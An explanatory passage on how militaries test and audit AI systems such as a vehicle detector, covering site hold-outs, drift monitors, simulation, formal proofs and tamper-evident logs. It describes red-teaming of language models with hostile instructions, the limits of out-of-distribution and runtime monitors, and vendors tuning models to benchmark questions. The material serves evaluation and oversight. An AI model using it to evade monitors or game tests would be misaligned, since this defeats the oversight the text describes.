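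To learn about unfamiliar places, testers and developers can hold out whole sites:

1. They sort the footage by site.
2. They set one site aside, train a model on the others and measure its recall on the missing site.
3. They repeat this until every site has had its turn, and report every result separately.

Suppose the developer of the vehicle detector has footage from ten sites. A random split gives a recall of 92 per cent. When the team holds out one site at a time, recall averages 83 per cent. It lies between 79 and 91 per cent at nine of the sites but is only 58 per cent on a salt flat. The approving authority should pay more attention to the 58 than to the average, because its troops will go to one particular place, where recall may be well below average.

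These results also give a rough bound on the chance that an eleventh site would score worse than the salt flat. If the new site comes from the same pool as the other ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the worst score, so the chance is 1 in 11. The authority would need to test 19 sites to bring it down to 1 in 20. This calculation does not show how much worse the new site might be.

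The bound applies only to sites drawn from the same pool as the test sites. Results from ten desert sites are weak evidence about performance in a snowy field in Ukraine, and adding ten more deserts would make the bound tighter without making it any more relevant. Hidden similarities among the test sites also limit the result. If the same camera filmed all ten sites, the test doesn't measure performance with a new camera.

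Testers can hold out sensors in the same way, but a programme with three cameras has only three results, which leaves a 1 in 4 chance that a fourth camera does worse than all of them. To test across time periods, they train on data from before a chosen date and test on later data. A random split by date would let the model learn from footage recorded after the test footage and hide any gradual change. Testing forward in time assumes that the coming year will differ from the past about as much as past years differed from one another, which is a poor assumption at the start of a war.

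Each round trains a new model, so none of the ten results describes build 12. They show how well the developer's training method works at an unseen site. To test build 12 directly, the tester has to withhold at least one site's footage from the developer from the start, which the Department of Defense manual's rules on independent test data allow. The best plan uses both methods, because the rotation shows how much results vary between sites.

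### Degrading the images on purpose

When testers have no footage from bad conditions, they can simulate some of those conditions. They take clips whose contents they know and add blur, haze, sensor noise or heavier compression in small steps, measuring recall after each one. The point where recall falls below the required level can become a limit in the operating envelope. If recall holds at 85 per cent until haze cuts contrast by half and then drops to 60, the approval can exclude thicker haze.

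The National Academies chapter warns that a little extra sensor noise, invisible to the human eye, can confuse a model, so the test should include such changes. The test should also reflect the hardware. Manson told The Wire China that some of the Pentagon's vessel-recognition algorithms run on feeds from craft with a single camera, where one drop of spray can interrupt tracking. A tester can easily add drops to recorded footage and find out how large they must be to do this.

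The method assumes that artificial haze affects the model in the same way as real haze. Testers can check this by comparing a few real hazy clips with artificial versions, and without that check the curve may be misleading. The method works best for faults that affect the whole image, such as a dirty lens or a poor video link. Snow is much harder to imitate because it hides wheels, covers roofs and changes where people drive. Filters also cannot make an intact tank look like one that has lost its turret. A detector can therefore pass every degraded-image test and still fail on an object missing from its developer's data.

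### Reweighting the test with unlabelled field footage

If a reconnaissance flight has filmed the valley, testers can use the footage to adjust the old result, even before anyone has labelled it. Suppose 160 of the 200 vehicles in build 12's test stood on open ground, where the detector found 95 per cent, and 40 stood among scrub, where it found 70 per cent. This gives the overall recall of 90 per cent. If the footage shows that 70 per cent of the valley is scrub, the expected recall there is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70, or 77.5 per cent.

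Most differences between the test range and the valley are harder to name than scrub. To account for them, a tester trains a second model to tell valley images from range images. The tester uses its output to give each test clip a weight, high for clips that resemble the valley and low for the rest, and then computes recall as a weighted average.

The adjustment makes the estimate less precise. Only 40 of the clips show vehicles among scrub, and these now carry most of the weight, so the 200 clips provide about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones. The margin of error on the adjusted figure of 77.5 per cent is about 10 points, compared with 4 points on the original 90 per cent.

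Reweighting assumes that the detector performs as well in the valley's scrub as in the range's scrub, and that the test contains some of everything the valley contains. Snow breaks the second assumption, because the test has no clips of snow to reweight. If the second model can separate valley from range almost perfectly, the old test is probably a poor guide to performance in the valley. My example also assumes that vehicles are spread evenly over the terrain, but drivers who fear drones will prefer the scrub.

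Unlabelled footage can also yield an estimate of the base rate, π. If the detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f, it draws a box in a share a = rπ + f(1 − π) of clips, so π = (a − f)/(r − f). If the detector with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate draws boxes in 575 of 10,000 valley clips, the estimated base rate is 1 per cent. But a false-alarm rate of 5.75 per cent would produce the same count if there were no vehicles. A test on 800 empty clips measures the false-alarm rate only to within about 1.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two cases. For rare targets, someone therefore has to label a sample of the field footage to estimate the base rate.

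### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to try to detect unfamiliar images. An engineer adds a monitor that measures how far each new image is from the training images, usually by comparing the patterns of numbers they produce inside the model. The engineer then sets a limit that, say, 5 per cent of familiar images exceed. In the field, the system withholds its boxes for any image over the limit and sends the image to an analyst.

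An auditor can test such a monitor with the held-out sites. If the monitor flags 40 per cent of images from the salt flat, where the detector's recall was 58 per cent, it misses the other 60 per cent even though the detector performs badly there. The auditor should also count the harmless images that the monitor flags, because analysts will switch off a monitor that flags every slight change in the colour of the sand. The National Academies chapter states that AI models cannot robustly detect data from outside the range of their training. It recommends using monitors to detect declining performance during use, and asks testers to make a model fail deliberately to check whether the monitor detects the failure.

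Monitors detect changed conditions more reliably from a batch of images than from a single image. Among 1,000 independent familiar images, the monitor above would normally flag between about 36 and 64. If it flags 120 of 1,000 in a week, something has changed, even if nobody can say which images the detector got wrong. This assumes that unfamiliar images will differ from the training images in a way the monitor measures.

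The monitor cannot detect a change in what an object's appearance indicates. Suppose fighters drove 80 of every 100 covered pickups when annotators labelled the data, and now drive 20. If a build labels all such pickups "military", its accuracy on them has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent. The monitor misses this because the images, the scores and the number of boxes have not changed. Reweighting and degraded-image tests miss it for the same reason. Only new labels from people who know who is driving the pickups can reveal it.

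### An enemy who reacts to the detector

Unlike the weather, an opponent can adapt to a detector. The National Academies chapter lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to attack an AI system without breaking into its software. An enemy who notices that vehicles parked in scrub survive will park the rest there too. Build 12's recall then falls from 90 per cent to the 70 per cent it achieved in scrub, although neither the detector nor the terrain has changed. Decoys raise the false-alarm rate by placing vehicle-like shapes on empty ground.

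For this reason, an average over conditions, however carefully weighted, is the wrong figure to plan with against a capable enemy. The worst result among the tested conditions is safer, provided each condition had enough trials. The 70 per cent in scrub was measured on only 40 vehicles, so the true figure could be 56 per cent. Even the worst result covers only the hiding places testers thought of. Red teams, who play the enemy in tests, can find more of them but not all.

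### Which shifts an audit can bound in advance

An audit can bound the effect of a changed base rate most firmly, provided that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in the field. If recall is 16 times the false-alarm rate and a unit needs at least half of its boxes to be right, at least 1 clip in 17 must show a vehicle. The approving authority can include that minimum in the operating envelope before the first flight, and the unit can use a labelled sample to check whether it is met.

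Testers can bound the effect of changed inputs on performance if they have sampled the new conditions or can imitate them convincingly. They can do this for haze, a dirty lens and, more loosely, another site from the same pool, but not for the valley in January until somebody films it in that month. A small local trial is often enough to catch the worst failures. With 50 independent vehicles, a measured recall of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points, which clearly separates it from 90 per cent. A trial of that size can therefore detect a collapse on the scale of Maven's in the Philippines, provided that the unit runs it before relying on the detector. Distinguishing 85 per cent from 90 takes many hundreds of vehicles.

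An audit can only name a future change of meaning, or a trick that the enemy has not yet tried, and require the unit to watch for it. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a set of slides from the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for monitoring deployed models for drift. It also lists as a risk that the services will field AI systems before testers can define adequate tests. Monitoring the vehicle detector would have to include sending someone to find out what a sample of the marked pickups were carrying and who was driving them.

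## What do simulation, adversarial testing and formal verification add?

Simulation lets testers run a system in conditions that nobody has recorded or that would be too dangerous to create, such as the valley in January or a missile attack on a crewed aircraft. In adversarial testing, they search deliberately for failures instead of waiting for a random sample to contain one. For a few narrow properties, formal verification can replace testing with mathematical proof.

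### Testing in a simulated world

To simulate the valley, engineers build a digital model of its terrain and add vehicles, snow and a low winter sun. A model of the camera computes what the drone would record, including blur, noise and compression. The tester feeds this video to build 12 and compares the boxes it draws with the positions of the vehicles. Those positions have no labelling errors because the engineers placed every vehicle. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular object or place, such as a single drone, that engineers keep updating with measurements from the real one.

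Simulation makes very large tests practical. The 30,000 trials that would take years with a real drone and truck take about a day on ten computers if each trial lasts half a minute. Running the trials faster than real time would shorten the test further, but the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems cautions that some decision software works properly only at normal speed.

The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software on the processors it will use in the field. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, any other approach risks missing important failure modes, so the government has to buy the rights to the software. Real analysts can watch the simulated video at their usual screens. If software stands in for the analysts, the result also depends on the programmers' assumptions about how carefully people check the system's output.

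If a model handles 30,000 independent simulated scenes without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in the simulator. That rate applies to the real valley only if the simulator reproduces everything that affects the model. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning models can be sensitive to features that people and older algorithms ignore. One such feature might be the regular texture of computer-drawn rock.

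### Checking the simulator against live trials

Pentagon policy requires officials to validate a simulation and accredit it for a specific use. To validate the valley simulator, a team might fly the drone over 200 parked vehicles, recreate each scene in the simulator, and run the same software build on both sets of video.

Suppose build 12 finds 180 of the 200 vehicles in each set, but only two of the 20 it missed live are among the 20 it missed in simulation. We would expect an overlap of two by chance, because a tenth of a tenth of 200 is two. The simulator gave the right recall but did not predict which vehicles the detector would miss. If 15 of the missed vehicles had been the same, the team would have good reason to think the simulator reproduced the causes of failure.

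The number of live trials also limits how precisely testers can verify a simulator's accuracy. Suppose a simulator predicts a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 300 live trials produce no failures. That result is consistent with the prediction, but by the rule of three it is also consistent with a rate close to 1 in 100.

Simulators are hardest to validate in the conditions where testers most want to use them. The Department of Defense acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation in conditions for which there is no live data, where the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Its guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests building a series of increasingly realistic simulators. For example, testers can check a fast simulator that treats falling snow as a grey filter against a slower, more detailed one that traces light through individual snowflakes. They can then check the detailed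 one against live trials, but only if someone has flown in snow.

Engineers can simulate only the conditions that they have thought of and know how to model. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems overstates what simulation can do when it credits it with addressing "all operational conditions and edge cases", though it also says that simulation should complement live testing and not replace it.

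### Combining simulated and live results

A programme usually gathers several kinds of evidence, from simulated scenes to field trials. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a journal paper that uses target detection as its example, explains that this evidence is hard to combine because contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different objectives and work at different levels of realism. The paper argues for planning tests so that their results form one body of evidence, and cites Bayesian methods as one way to combine them.

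One method uses live trials to correct simulation results. Suppose a detector finds 84 per cent of the vehicles in 10,000 simulated scenes. The team picks 200 of those scenes at random and stages them in live trials. In ten of them, the detector misses a vehicle that it found in simulation, and in four it finds one that it had missed. The live detection rate is therefore 3 points lower, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 scenes is 81 per cent. Its margin of error is just under 4 points, compared with more than 5 for the live trials alone, because the simulated and live results match closely scene by scene. But the team has to be able to stage any scene that the random draw selects, so a trial held in July could not cover scenes with January snow.

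To estimate how often a rare failure occurs, testers can count each simulated trial as a fraction of a live one. If 300 live trials and 10,000 simulated ones produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on the fraction chosen.

| Weight of a simulated trial | Equivalent live trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 1/10 | 1,300 | 0.23% |
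| 1 | 10,300 | 0.03% |

The weight given to simulation results is a judgement about the simulator, and running more simulations provides no evidence for that judgement. An approving authority should ask to see the bound at several weights, including zero.

### Errors that the simulator and the model share

Developers also use simulators to produce training images, so a model can learn to rely on features that exist only in the simulator. Suppose the software draws a crisp shadow under every vehicle, and the model learns to look for the shadow. It will do well on new scenes from the same simulator but miss vehicles under an overcast sky. More simulated trials would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy in the simulator, but not of its accuracy in the field.

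Real footage that the developer has never seen is the best protection. A second simulator helps if a different team built it, although both teams may have used the same terrain library or the same mistaken sensor model. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulations to keep evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington policy institute CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors the same validated simulation tools. This would avoid duplicated work, and one well-checked simulator may be better than several improvised ones. But developers and testers would then share any errors left in the tool, so live trials would become more important as an independent check.

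### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They may alter what a sensor sees, feed the system corrupted data or give a language model hostile instructions. They produce a list of failures and the inputs that caused them. Each confirmed failure proves that the tested version can fail in that way, even if its average score is high. Because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, testers have to repeat a successful attack to learn how often it works.

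A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because the attempts are not a random sample of the conditions the unit will encounter. A red team could try 30,000 paint patterns and still miss a failure that depends on the drone's altitude. To draw a conclusion from a clean result, an auditor needs to know how likely the team was to find a failure if one existed.

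The organisers of an adversarial test can estimate how many flaws a team has missed by planting some beforehand. If the team finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, it would probably find about four in five others of the same kind. The organisers can also have two teams test the system separately. Suppose one finds 40 distinct failures, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If its 30 failures are also 30 per cent of all failures, there are about 100 in total, of which the teams together have found 58. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap.

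Neither estimate covers an attack that neither team would think of. The Department of Defense lists assumptions about the adversary's behaviour as a limitation of adversarial testing and recommends repeating the tests as knowledge of the system grows.

### The Pentagon's medical chatbot exercise

In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a red-teaming exercise on language models in military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a technology company, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health-record systems. According to the press release, which Dark Reading published as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military* (2025), more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular models. They tested them for two prospective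 uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

The release does not give the number of attempts, so the 800 findings cannot be converted into an error rate. They could come from one in ten of 8,000 attempts or one in a hundred of 80,000. Even with that number, the rate would show how often the models failed when people tried to provoke mistakes, not when doctors asked ordinary questions. The findings were also only "potential" problems, so some may not have survived review, and several participants may have reported the same one. The total combines three models and two uses, so a hospital choosing a model to summarise notes cannot tell which did best.

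The exercise does support the claim that practitioners could find many apparent problems in these models before any hospital relied on them. Its organisers planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. With a fixed set of questions, testers can calculate a failure rate and compare vendors. But the questions would be based on weaknesses participants found in three particular models. A newer model could answer them all correctly and still have other weaknesses, or its developer could have trained it on the questions.

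### Proving a property

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. A proof covers every input in a defined range, including those nobody would think to test.

Take a tiny neural network that sets the speed of a driverless truck. Its input is the distance d to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 100 metres, and its output is a speed v in metres per second. It has two internal units, a and b:

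a = max(0, 0.1d − 1)

b = max(0, 0.1d − 6)

v = 2a − 2b

The property to prove is that v does not exceed 12 at any distance in the range. Up to 60 metres, b is zero and a is at most 5, so v is at most 10. Beyond 60 metres both units are active, and v is 2(0.1d − 1) − 2(0.1d − 6), which always equals 10. These two calculations cover all of the infinitely many distances between 0 and 100 metres, so the network never commands more than 10 metres per second.

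Larger networks are harder to verify because each neuron can be either active or at zero. Two neurons give at most four combinations, but 50 give up to about a million billion. Specialised programs avoid checking most of these. The Department of Defense cites one program that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that the networks in large language models are orders of magnitude bigger.

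The proof also has limits. It assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the truck's computer rounds numbers, so a margin between the proved maximum of 10 metres per second and the permitted 12 is useful. It covers only the stated range of inputs, and only the commanded speed, which the truck could exceed downhill. It also does not show that the sensor is accurate. If the sensor reports 80 metres when a person is standing 8 metres away, the network will command 10 metres per second without contradicting the proof.

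Formal verification cannot prove that a model recognises civilians. The proof would have to show that the model outputs "civilian" for every image showing a civilian, which requires an exact description of those images as arrays of pixel values. Nobody can write that description, and if engineers could, they would not need to train a model. Even a perfect description of appearance would not be enough, since a fighter and a farmer can look the same from above.

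Engineers can sometimes prove the weaker claim that, for one particular image, changing any of the pixels by up to two brightness levels will not alter the recogniser's label. If the original label is wrong, the proof shows only that the model will give the same wrong label after any of those changes.

Formal proof is often more useful for the ordinary software around the model than for the model itself. Engineers can prove, for example, that a program never passes on a command to fire without a signal from the operator, whatever the model outputs. The proof holds regardless of how well the model recognises objects or whether the operator had good reason to approve.

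### Runtime assurance

The same idea can protect a vehicle while it is operating. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an unverified component and switches control to a simpler, more dependable backup when it detects danger. Because the monitor and the backup are simple, engineers have a better chance of verifying them.

Suppose a trained model drives the truck at up to 10 metres per second inside a fenced area, and the monitor checks whether the truck can still stop before the fence. If braking begins after *t* seconds and the truck then decelerates at *a* metres per second squared, its stopping distance from speed *v* is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At full speed, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that is 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres. The monitor therefore applies the brakes when a truck heading for the fence at full speed comes within 17.5 metres of it. The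 truck should stay inside even if the model steers it straight at the fence.

On wet ground, braking might fall to 2 m/s². The truck then needs 30 metres to stop and goes 12.5 metres past the fence. The monitor's calculation is still correct, but the braking rate it assumes is wrong. Testers have to measure the braking on real ground, along with the delay and the error in the truck's position. They should also record every time the monitor intervenes, because a run may have been safe only because the monitor prevented a crash.

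The Department of Defense says testers also need to check that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is unreliable, that switching in each direction is quick, and that the backup performs the mission adequately. If the backup is a person, testers need to consider attention, fatigue and response time. They also have to look for harmful interactions, such as rapid switching back and forth. The department cautions that this arrangement can make poor performance harder to diagnose than in a system with a single model.

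Runtime assurance works best when a computer can measure danger directly, as it can with speed, height or distance from a boundary. Even then, the Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary that depends on many quantities. The task is harder for build 12, because a monitor that could tell when the detector had mislabelled a civilian vehicle would itself need to identify the vehicle, and a simple program that could do that would make the detector unnecessary. A monitor can prevent a weapon from firing outside an approved area, which limits where a mistaken label can cause harm but doesn't make mistakes inside the area less likely.

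### The evaluation harness sought in 2026

An evaluation harness is software that gives a model a set of tasks, records its outputs and scores them. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to propose one under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the unit was working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and wanted a harness that could assess any vendor's AI system against government criteria. The harness had to run on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

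The request covered simulation and red-teaming. The harness had to reproduce operational stress and poor network connections under controlled conditions, and run adversarial prompts and attack patterns automatically. Peck, writing in Military Times, reports that it also had to audit AI agents safely and compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. That comparison would supply the human baseline that Maven's early testers lacked.

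With a common harness, officials could compare vendors on the same tasks and repeat the tests whenever a new model came out. Automation makes known attacks easy to repeat, but a model that resists them all may still fail against a new attack. Repeated use also gives vendors a reason to tune their models to the tests. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* lists resistance to such gaming among the requirements for the benchmarks, along with realistic scenarios and performance baselines from open models. Companies had until 24 March to respond. As of October 2026, no award appears to have been publicly announced.

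## What can documentation and traceability requirements prove?

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, model version, settings and people produced a given output. The official who approves build 12 was probably not at the desert ranges during testing and has to rely on a report and a folder of files. An investigator who asks a year later why a patrol stopped the wrong truck also has to rely on files.

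### What an auditor asks for

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, organises records around claims about the system. The evidence for those claims ranges from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. For the vehicle detector, an auditor would ask for:

- the place, date and camera for every clip, and each annotator's own labels before anyone merged them
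- the training code and settings, the list of training clips, and the builds that the developer tried and rejected
- the exact versions of the model and of all the software around it, including the threshold
- the dated test plan and the raw result for every clip, including results from abandoned runs
- the known weaknesses and the approved uses
- the logs that the system will keep in the field, with a sample.

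Records of rejected builds matter because a developer can select a build that scored well by luck. Suppose 20 builds all have a true recall of 90 per cent, and the developer tests each on 200 vehicles. If their errors are unrelated, the best build will score about 94 per cent by chance. An auditor who sees only that build cannot correct for this. A dated test plan offers similar protection, because it shows that the tester chose the measure before seeing the results.

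Developers often list a model's weaknesses and approved uses in a model card, a short document that accompanies the model. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026), a proposal for US government agencies by a physician with legal training, would require a card for every model that agencies share, along with evidence of where the training data came from and results for subgroups. A card can list only the weaknesses that somebody has looked for. If a detector's card lists no problems with snow, the detector may work in snow, or nobody may have tested it there.

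### The smallest useful record

Suppose an outsider wants to repeat build 12's test and later reconstruct what happened when the detector marked a truck at 02:14 one night. The table shows roughly the minimum they would need.

| Item | Test on the ranges | Field output at 02:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 clips and their labels, version 3 | The video as the model received it |
| Model, software and hardware | Build 12, compressed, with a list of every other component | The same list, read from the ground station that night |
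| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Scoring rule | A clip counts as marked if any box in it reaches the threshold | None |
| Output | Every possible box and its score | The box and its score, 0.72 |
| Person | None | An analyst reported "truck" at 02:14:31 |

The outsider can use the test column to run the model on the same clips and compare the new scores with the old. This does not require the training data, because the model file already contains everything the model learned from them. An auditor would need the training data to check whether test clips had leaked into training.

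If the record omits the data version, an outsider can no longer use it to check whether the reported figure was right. For example, annotators might discover after the test that ten clips labelled "empty" contain a vehicle, and correct the labels. If the detector had drawn a box in eight of the ten, an outsider who unknowingly uses the corrected set will get a precision of 84 per cent instead of the reported 80, and cannot tell whether the model changed, the tester miscounted, or the labels are different.

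If the threshold is removed from the test record, an investigator can still narrow it down, because the report gives 225 marked clips and the threshold must therefore lie between the 225th and 226th highest clip scores. In the field there is no such total, and the integrator can change the setting at any time. Suppose a second truck passed at 02:40, nobody reported it, and the stored score is 0.58. At a threshold of 0.60, no box would have appeared on the screen. If someone had lowered the threshold to 0.50 that week, the analyst would have had a box in view and done nothing about it. Without the setting, an investigator cannot tell whether the machine or the analyst missed the truck.

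Finally, remove the operator's action. A patrol stopped the first truck at 02:50, and the occupants turned out to be farmers. The remaining entries establish that the detector had marked the truck 36 minutes earlier. But the analyst might have dismissed the box, and the patrol might have acted on a radio tip. Nobody can now say whether the detector contributed to the mistake. (Even the full entry has limits, since it records when the analyst reported the truck and not what the analyst checked first.)

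A repeated run may not match the original to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, and parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order. With four significant digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can push a score of 0.6001 below the threshold. The auditor should agree on a tolerance with the tester beforehand and check clips near the threshold separately.

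Logs for language models have to include more. Many models choose each word partly at random, so the log has to include the settings for that choice, along with the full text given to the model and any documents the software retrieved for it. For an agent, the log also has to include every tool call and its result, because a database the agent searched in March will have different contents in June. Repeating a run exactly is often impossible, so the stored output may be the only evidence of what the user read.

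### Evidence that a step took place

A signed checklist shows only that someone signed it. Files that the work itself produces are better evidence, because they are harder to fake and an auditor can check them for signs of shortcuts.

An auditor can test the claim that two people independently labelled every frame by comparing their separate sets of labels. Two people judging blurred trucks will disagree on some of them, so if the auditor finds no disagreement in 30,000 frames, the second annotator probably copied the first. If they disagree on 4 per cent of the frames, the claim is more credible, and the auditor also learns something about how hard the images are to label. The auditor could not learn either of these things from the merged labels alone.

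### Matching the tested version to the delivered one

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file alters about half the bits of the code. The chance that two different files share a code by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair.

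The tester computes the hash of build 12's model file and writes it in the test report. When the unit receives the detector, a technician computes the hash of the installed file. If the hashes match, the two files are identical.

The comparison covers only the files that the tester chose to hash. The same model can behave differently with another threshold, another video decoder or a new version of the image-resizing software. The tester should therefore list the hashes of all the components and settings, then hash the list. A mismatch can be harmless. If the integrator compresses the model after the test, its hash changes completely even if the detector behaves almost as before. The simplest remedy is to test and hash the compressed version.

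The reference hash also needs protection. If the same supplier provides both the file and the hash, a match doesn't show that the file is the version that was tested. The testers can prevent this problem by digitally signing the report that contains the hash, which lets anyone check who issued it and that nobody has changed it. A compromised ground station could still report the expected hash while running different software, so a technician should compute the hash on a separate, trusted computer.

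Hashes can also help detect some leakage between datasets. An auditor can compare the hashes of all the training frames with those of all the test frames and find every exact copy in minutes. But two successive frames from one flight look the same to a person and differ in a few pixels, so their hashes are unrelated. The auditor needs the flight numbers to find these near-copies.

### Designing a log for investigators

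Samuel wants logs that record inputs, model versions, outputs and key human decisions, and that reveal any tampering. One way to reveal tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

A person who controls the whole log could rewrite every entry from 500 onwards and recalculate all the hashes. If the system sends its latest hash to an outside office every hour, any later change to entries from before the last deposit will contradict the hash that the office holds. The office learns nothing about the log's contents. The chain cannot reveal events that the software never logged, but investigators can look for such gaps by comparing the log with independent records, such as the drone's own flight data.

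Engineers also have to decide which clips to keep. If they save only those in which the detector drew a box, a unit can use the log to estimate precision but not recall, because the log leaves out the vehicles the detector missed. For example, an eight-hour shift has 960 half-minute clips. If one clip in 100 shows a vehicle, and the detector has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 55 clips would have boxes. Saving only those would cut storage by 94 per cent, but it would discard the clips of the roughly two vehicles missed each shift, which may be the ones an investigator needs most.

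Keeping a random tenth of the other clips would let the unit estimate recall over several months, though the clip of any particular missed truck would probably have been deleted. For a single video feed, it is often practical to keep everything for a while. At 5 megabits per second, a shift produces 18 gigabytes, and 30 days of round-the-clock video fit on a two-terabyte disk. When someone reports an incident, the unit can then keep the relevant part for longer. Samuel proposes fixed reviews after 30, 90 and 180 days, so the retention period should be longer than the time until the review that will use the data.

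The log should also record separate times for when the camera captured a frame, when the box appeared and when the analyst acted. If the video arrives eight seconds late, as some data reportedly did in Ukraine, a truck moving at 15 metres per second has travelled 120 metres by the time the analyst sees the frame. An investigator with only one timestamp might wrongly conclude that the analyst had directed the patrol to an empty stretch of road.

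### What a complete record leaves unexplained

A project can fully document a detector that performs poorly. The later build that classified 30 of 100 civilian vehicles as military could have complete data records, matching hashes and an unaltered log. This documentation would not make the build safer to use, though it would make the error easier to find if the testers had reported civilian vehicles separately.

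Records also do not explain why a neural network gave a particular output. In conventional software, engineers trace each system requirement to detailed instructions for the code, then to the code and its tests, and back again. If a program must ignore objects shorter than three metres, a reviewer can find the line that does it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, acknowledges that with machine learning this traceability is often lost at the level of detailed instructions. No line of build 12 contains the rule for recognising a truck, because the rule is spread over millions of numbers that training produced.

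An investigator with the complete record could recalculate every step that led to the score of 0.72 and still not have a reason that a commander would understand. But the investigator could use the record to run experiments, such as erasing the truck's shadow from the frame and running build 12 again. If the score fell from 0.72 to 0.31, that would be useful evidence that the detector relied heavily on the shadow in that image. The drop may partly reflect the editing, though, because the edited image may look unlike anything in the training data.

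The ministry accepts that it can be impossible to explain an individual decision in human terms. It relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk, and forbids using AI where difficulty in assuring it makes the risk too great.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) distinguishes several sources of opacity, and documentation helps with some more than others. Good records can remedy missing information about the data and missing procedures. They also help when a fault arises from the interaction of a sensor, a classifier and a screen, as long as each component has its own log. They do little to explain a model whose internal reasoning nobody can read. When the obstacle is secrecy, the records may exist but be withheld from the person asking.

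### Which requirements bind, and whom

The Pentagon adopted "traceable" as one of its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for methods, data sources and documentation to be auditable. It is department policy, but it doesn't specify which files a project must keep. In November 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which offers assessments and templates for applying the principles. Its use is voluntary. The firmest US rule for an auditor is in the operational test manual, which gives test agencies access to training data and model specifications.

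Congressional auditors were still judging projects against the department's responsible-AI guidelines in October 2026, and they found that projects did not always follow them. None of these documents is a statute, so the board that the Secretary of War created in January 2026 to waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive their documentation rules too.

JSP 936 is more specific. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Teams must record the provenance of data from collection until the AI ingests them, and keep all data that influence the output under version control. They must supply every model for real-world use with the information people need to judge the risk of using it, which should include its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. They should also document their design choices and keep version-controlled plans. The published directive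 requires teams to monitor performance in use, but contains no explicit duty to log individual outputs or to identify versions by hash. It therefore covers the test column of the table above much better than the field column.

The directive binds the ministry's staff, including the armed forces, and binds suppliers through their contracts. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the added risk. In its cover note, the ministry calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state". Each year, the executive board of each major defence organisation must send the ministry's second most senior official a statement of ethical assurance, supported by auditable evidence.

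In mid-2026, researchers were still working out how to apply the directive. PulseAugur, a site that indexes research papers, lists a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical challenges of doing so. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duties to monitor models and reassess modified ones have not yet led to concrete contracting arrangements. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026.

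Outsiders can see only some of the supporting guidance. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a research tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, the second part of JSP 936 is not public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

The principles of responsible AI use that NATO members adopted in 2021 include traceability. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board then began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The UK ministry said in November 2024 that the standard was still being developed, and no finished version appears to be public as of October 2026. A finished standard would normally bind a member country only after its government adopted it. For now, a supplier cannot show a NATO certificate in place of test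 results.

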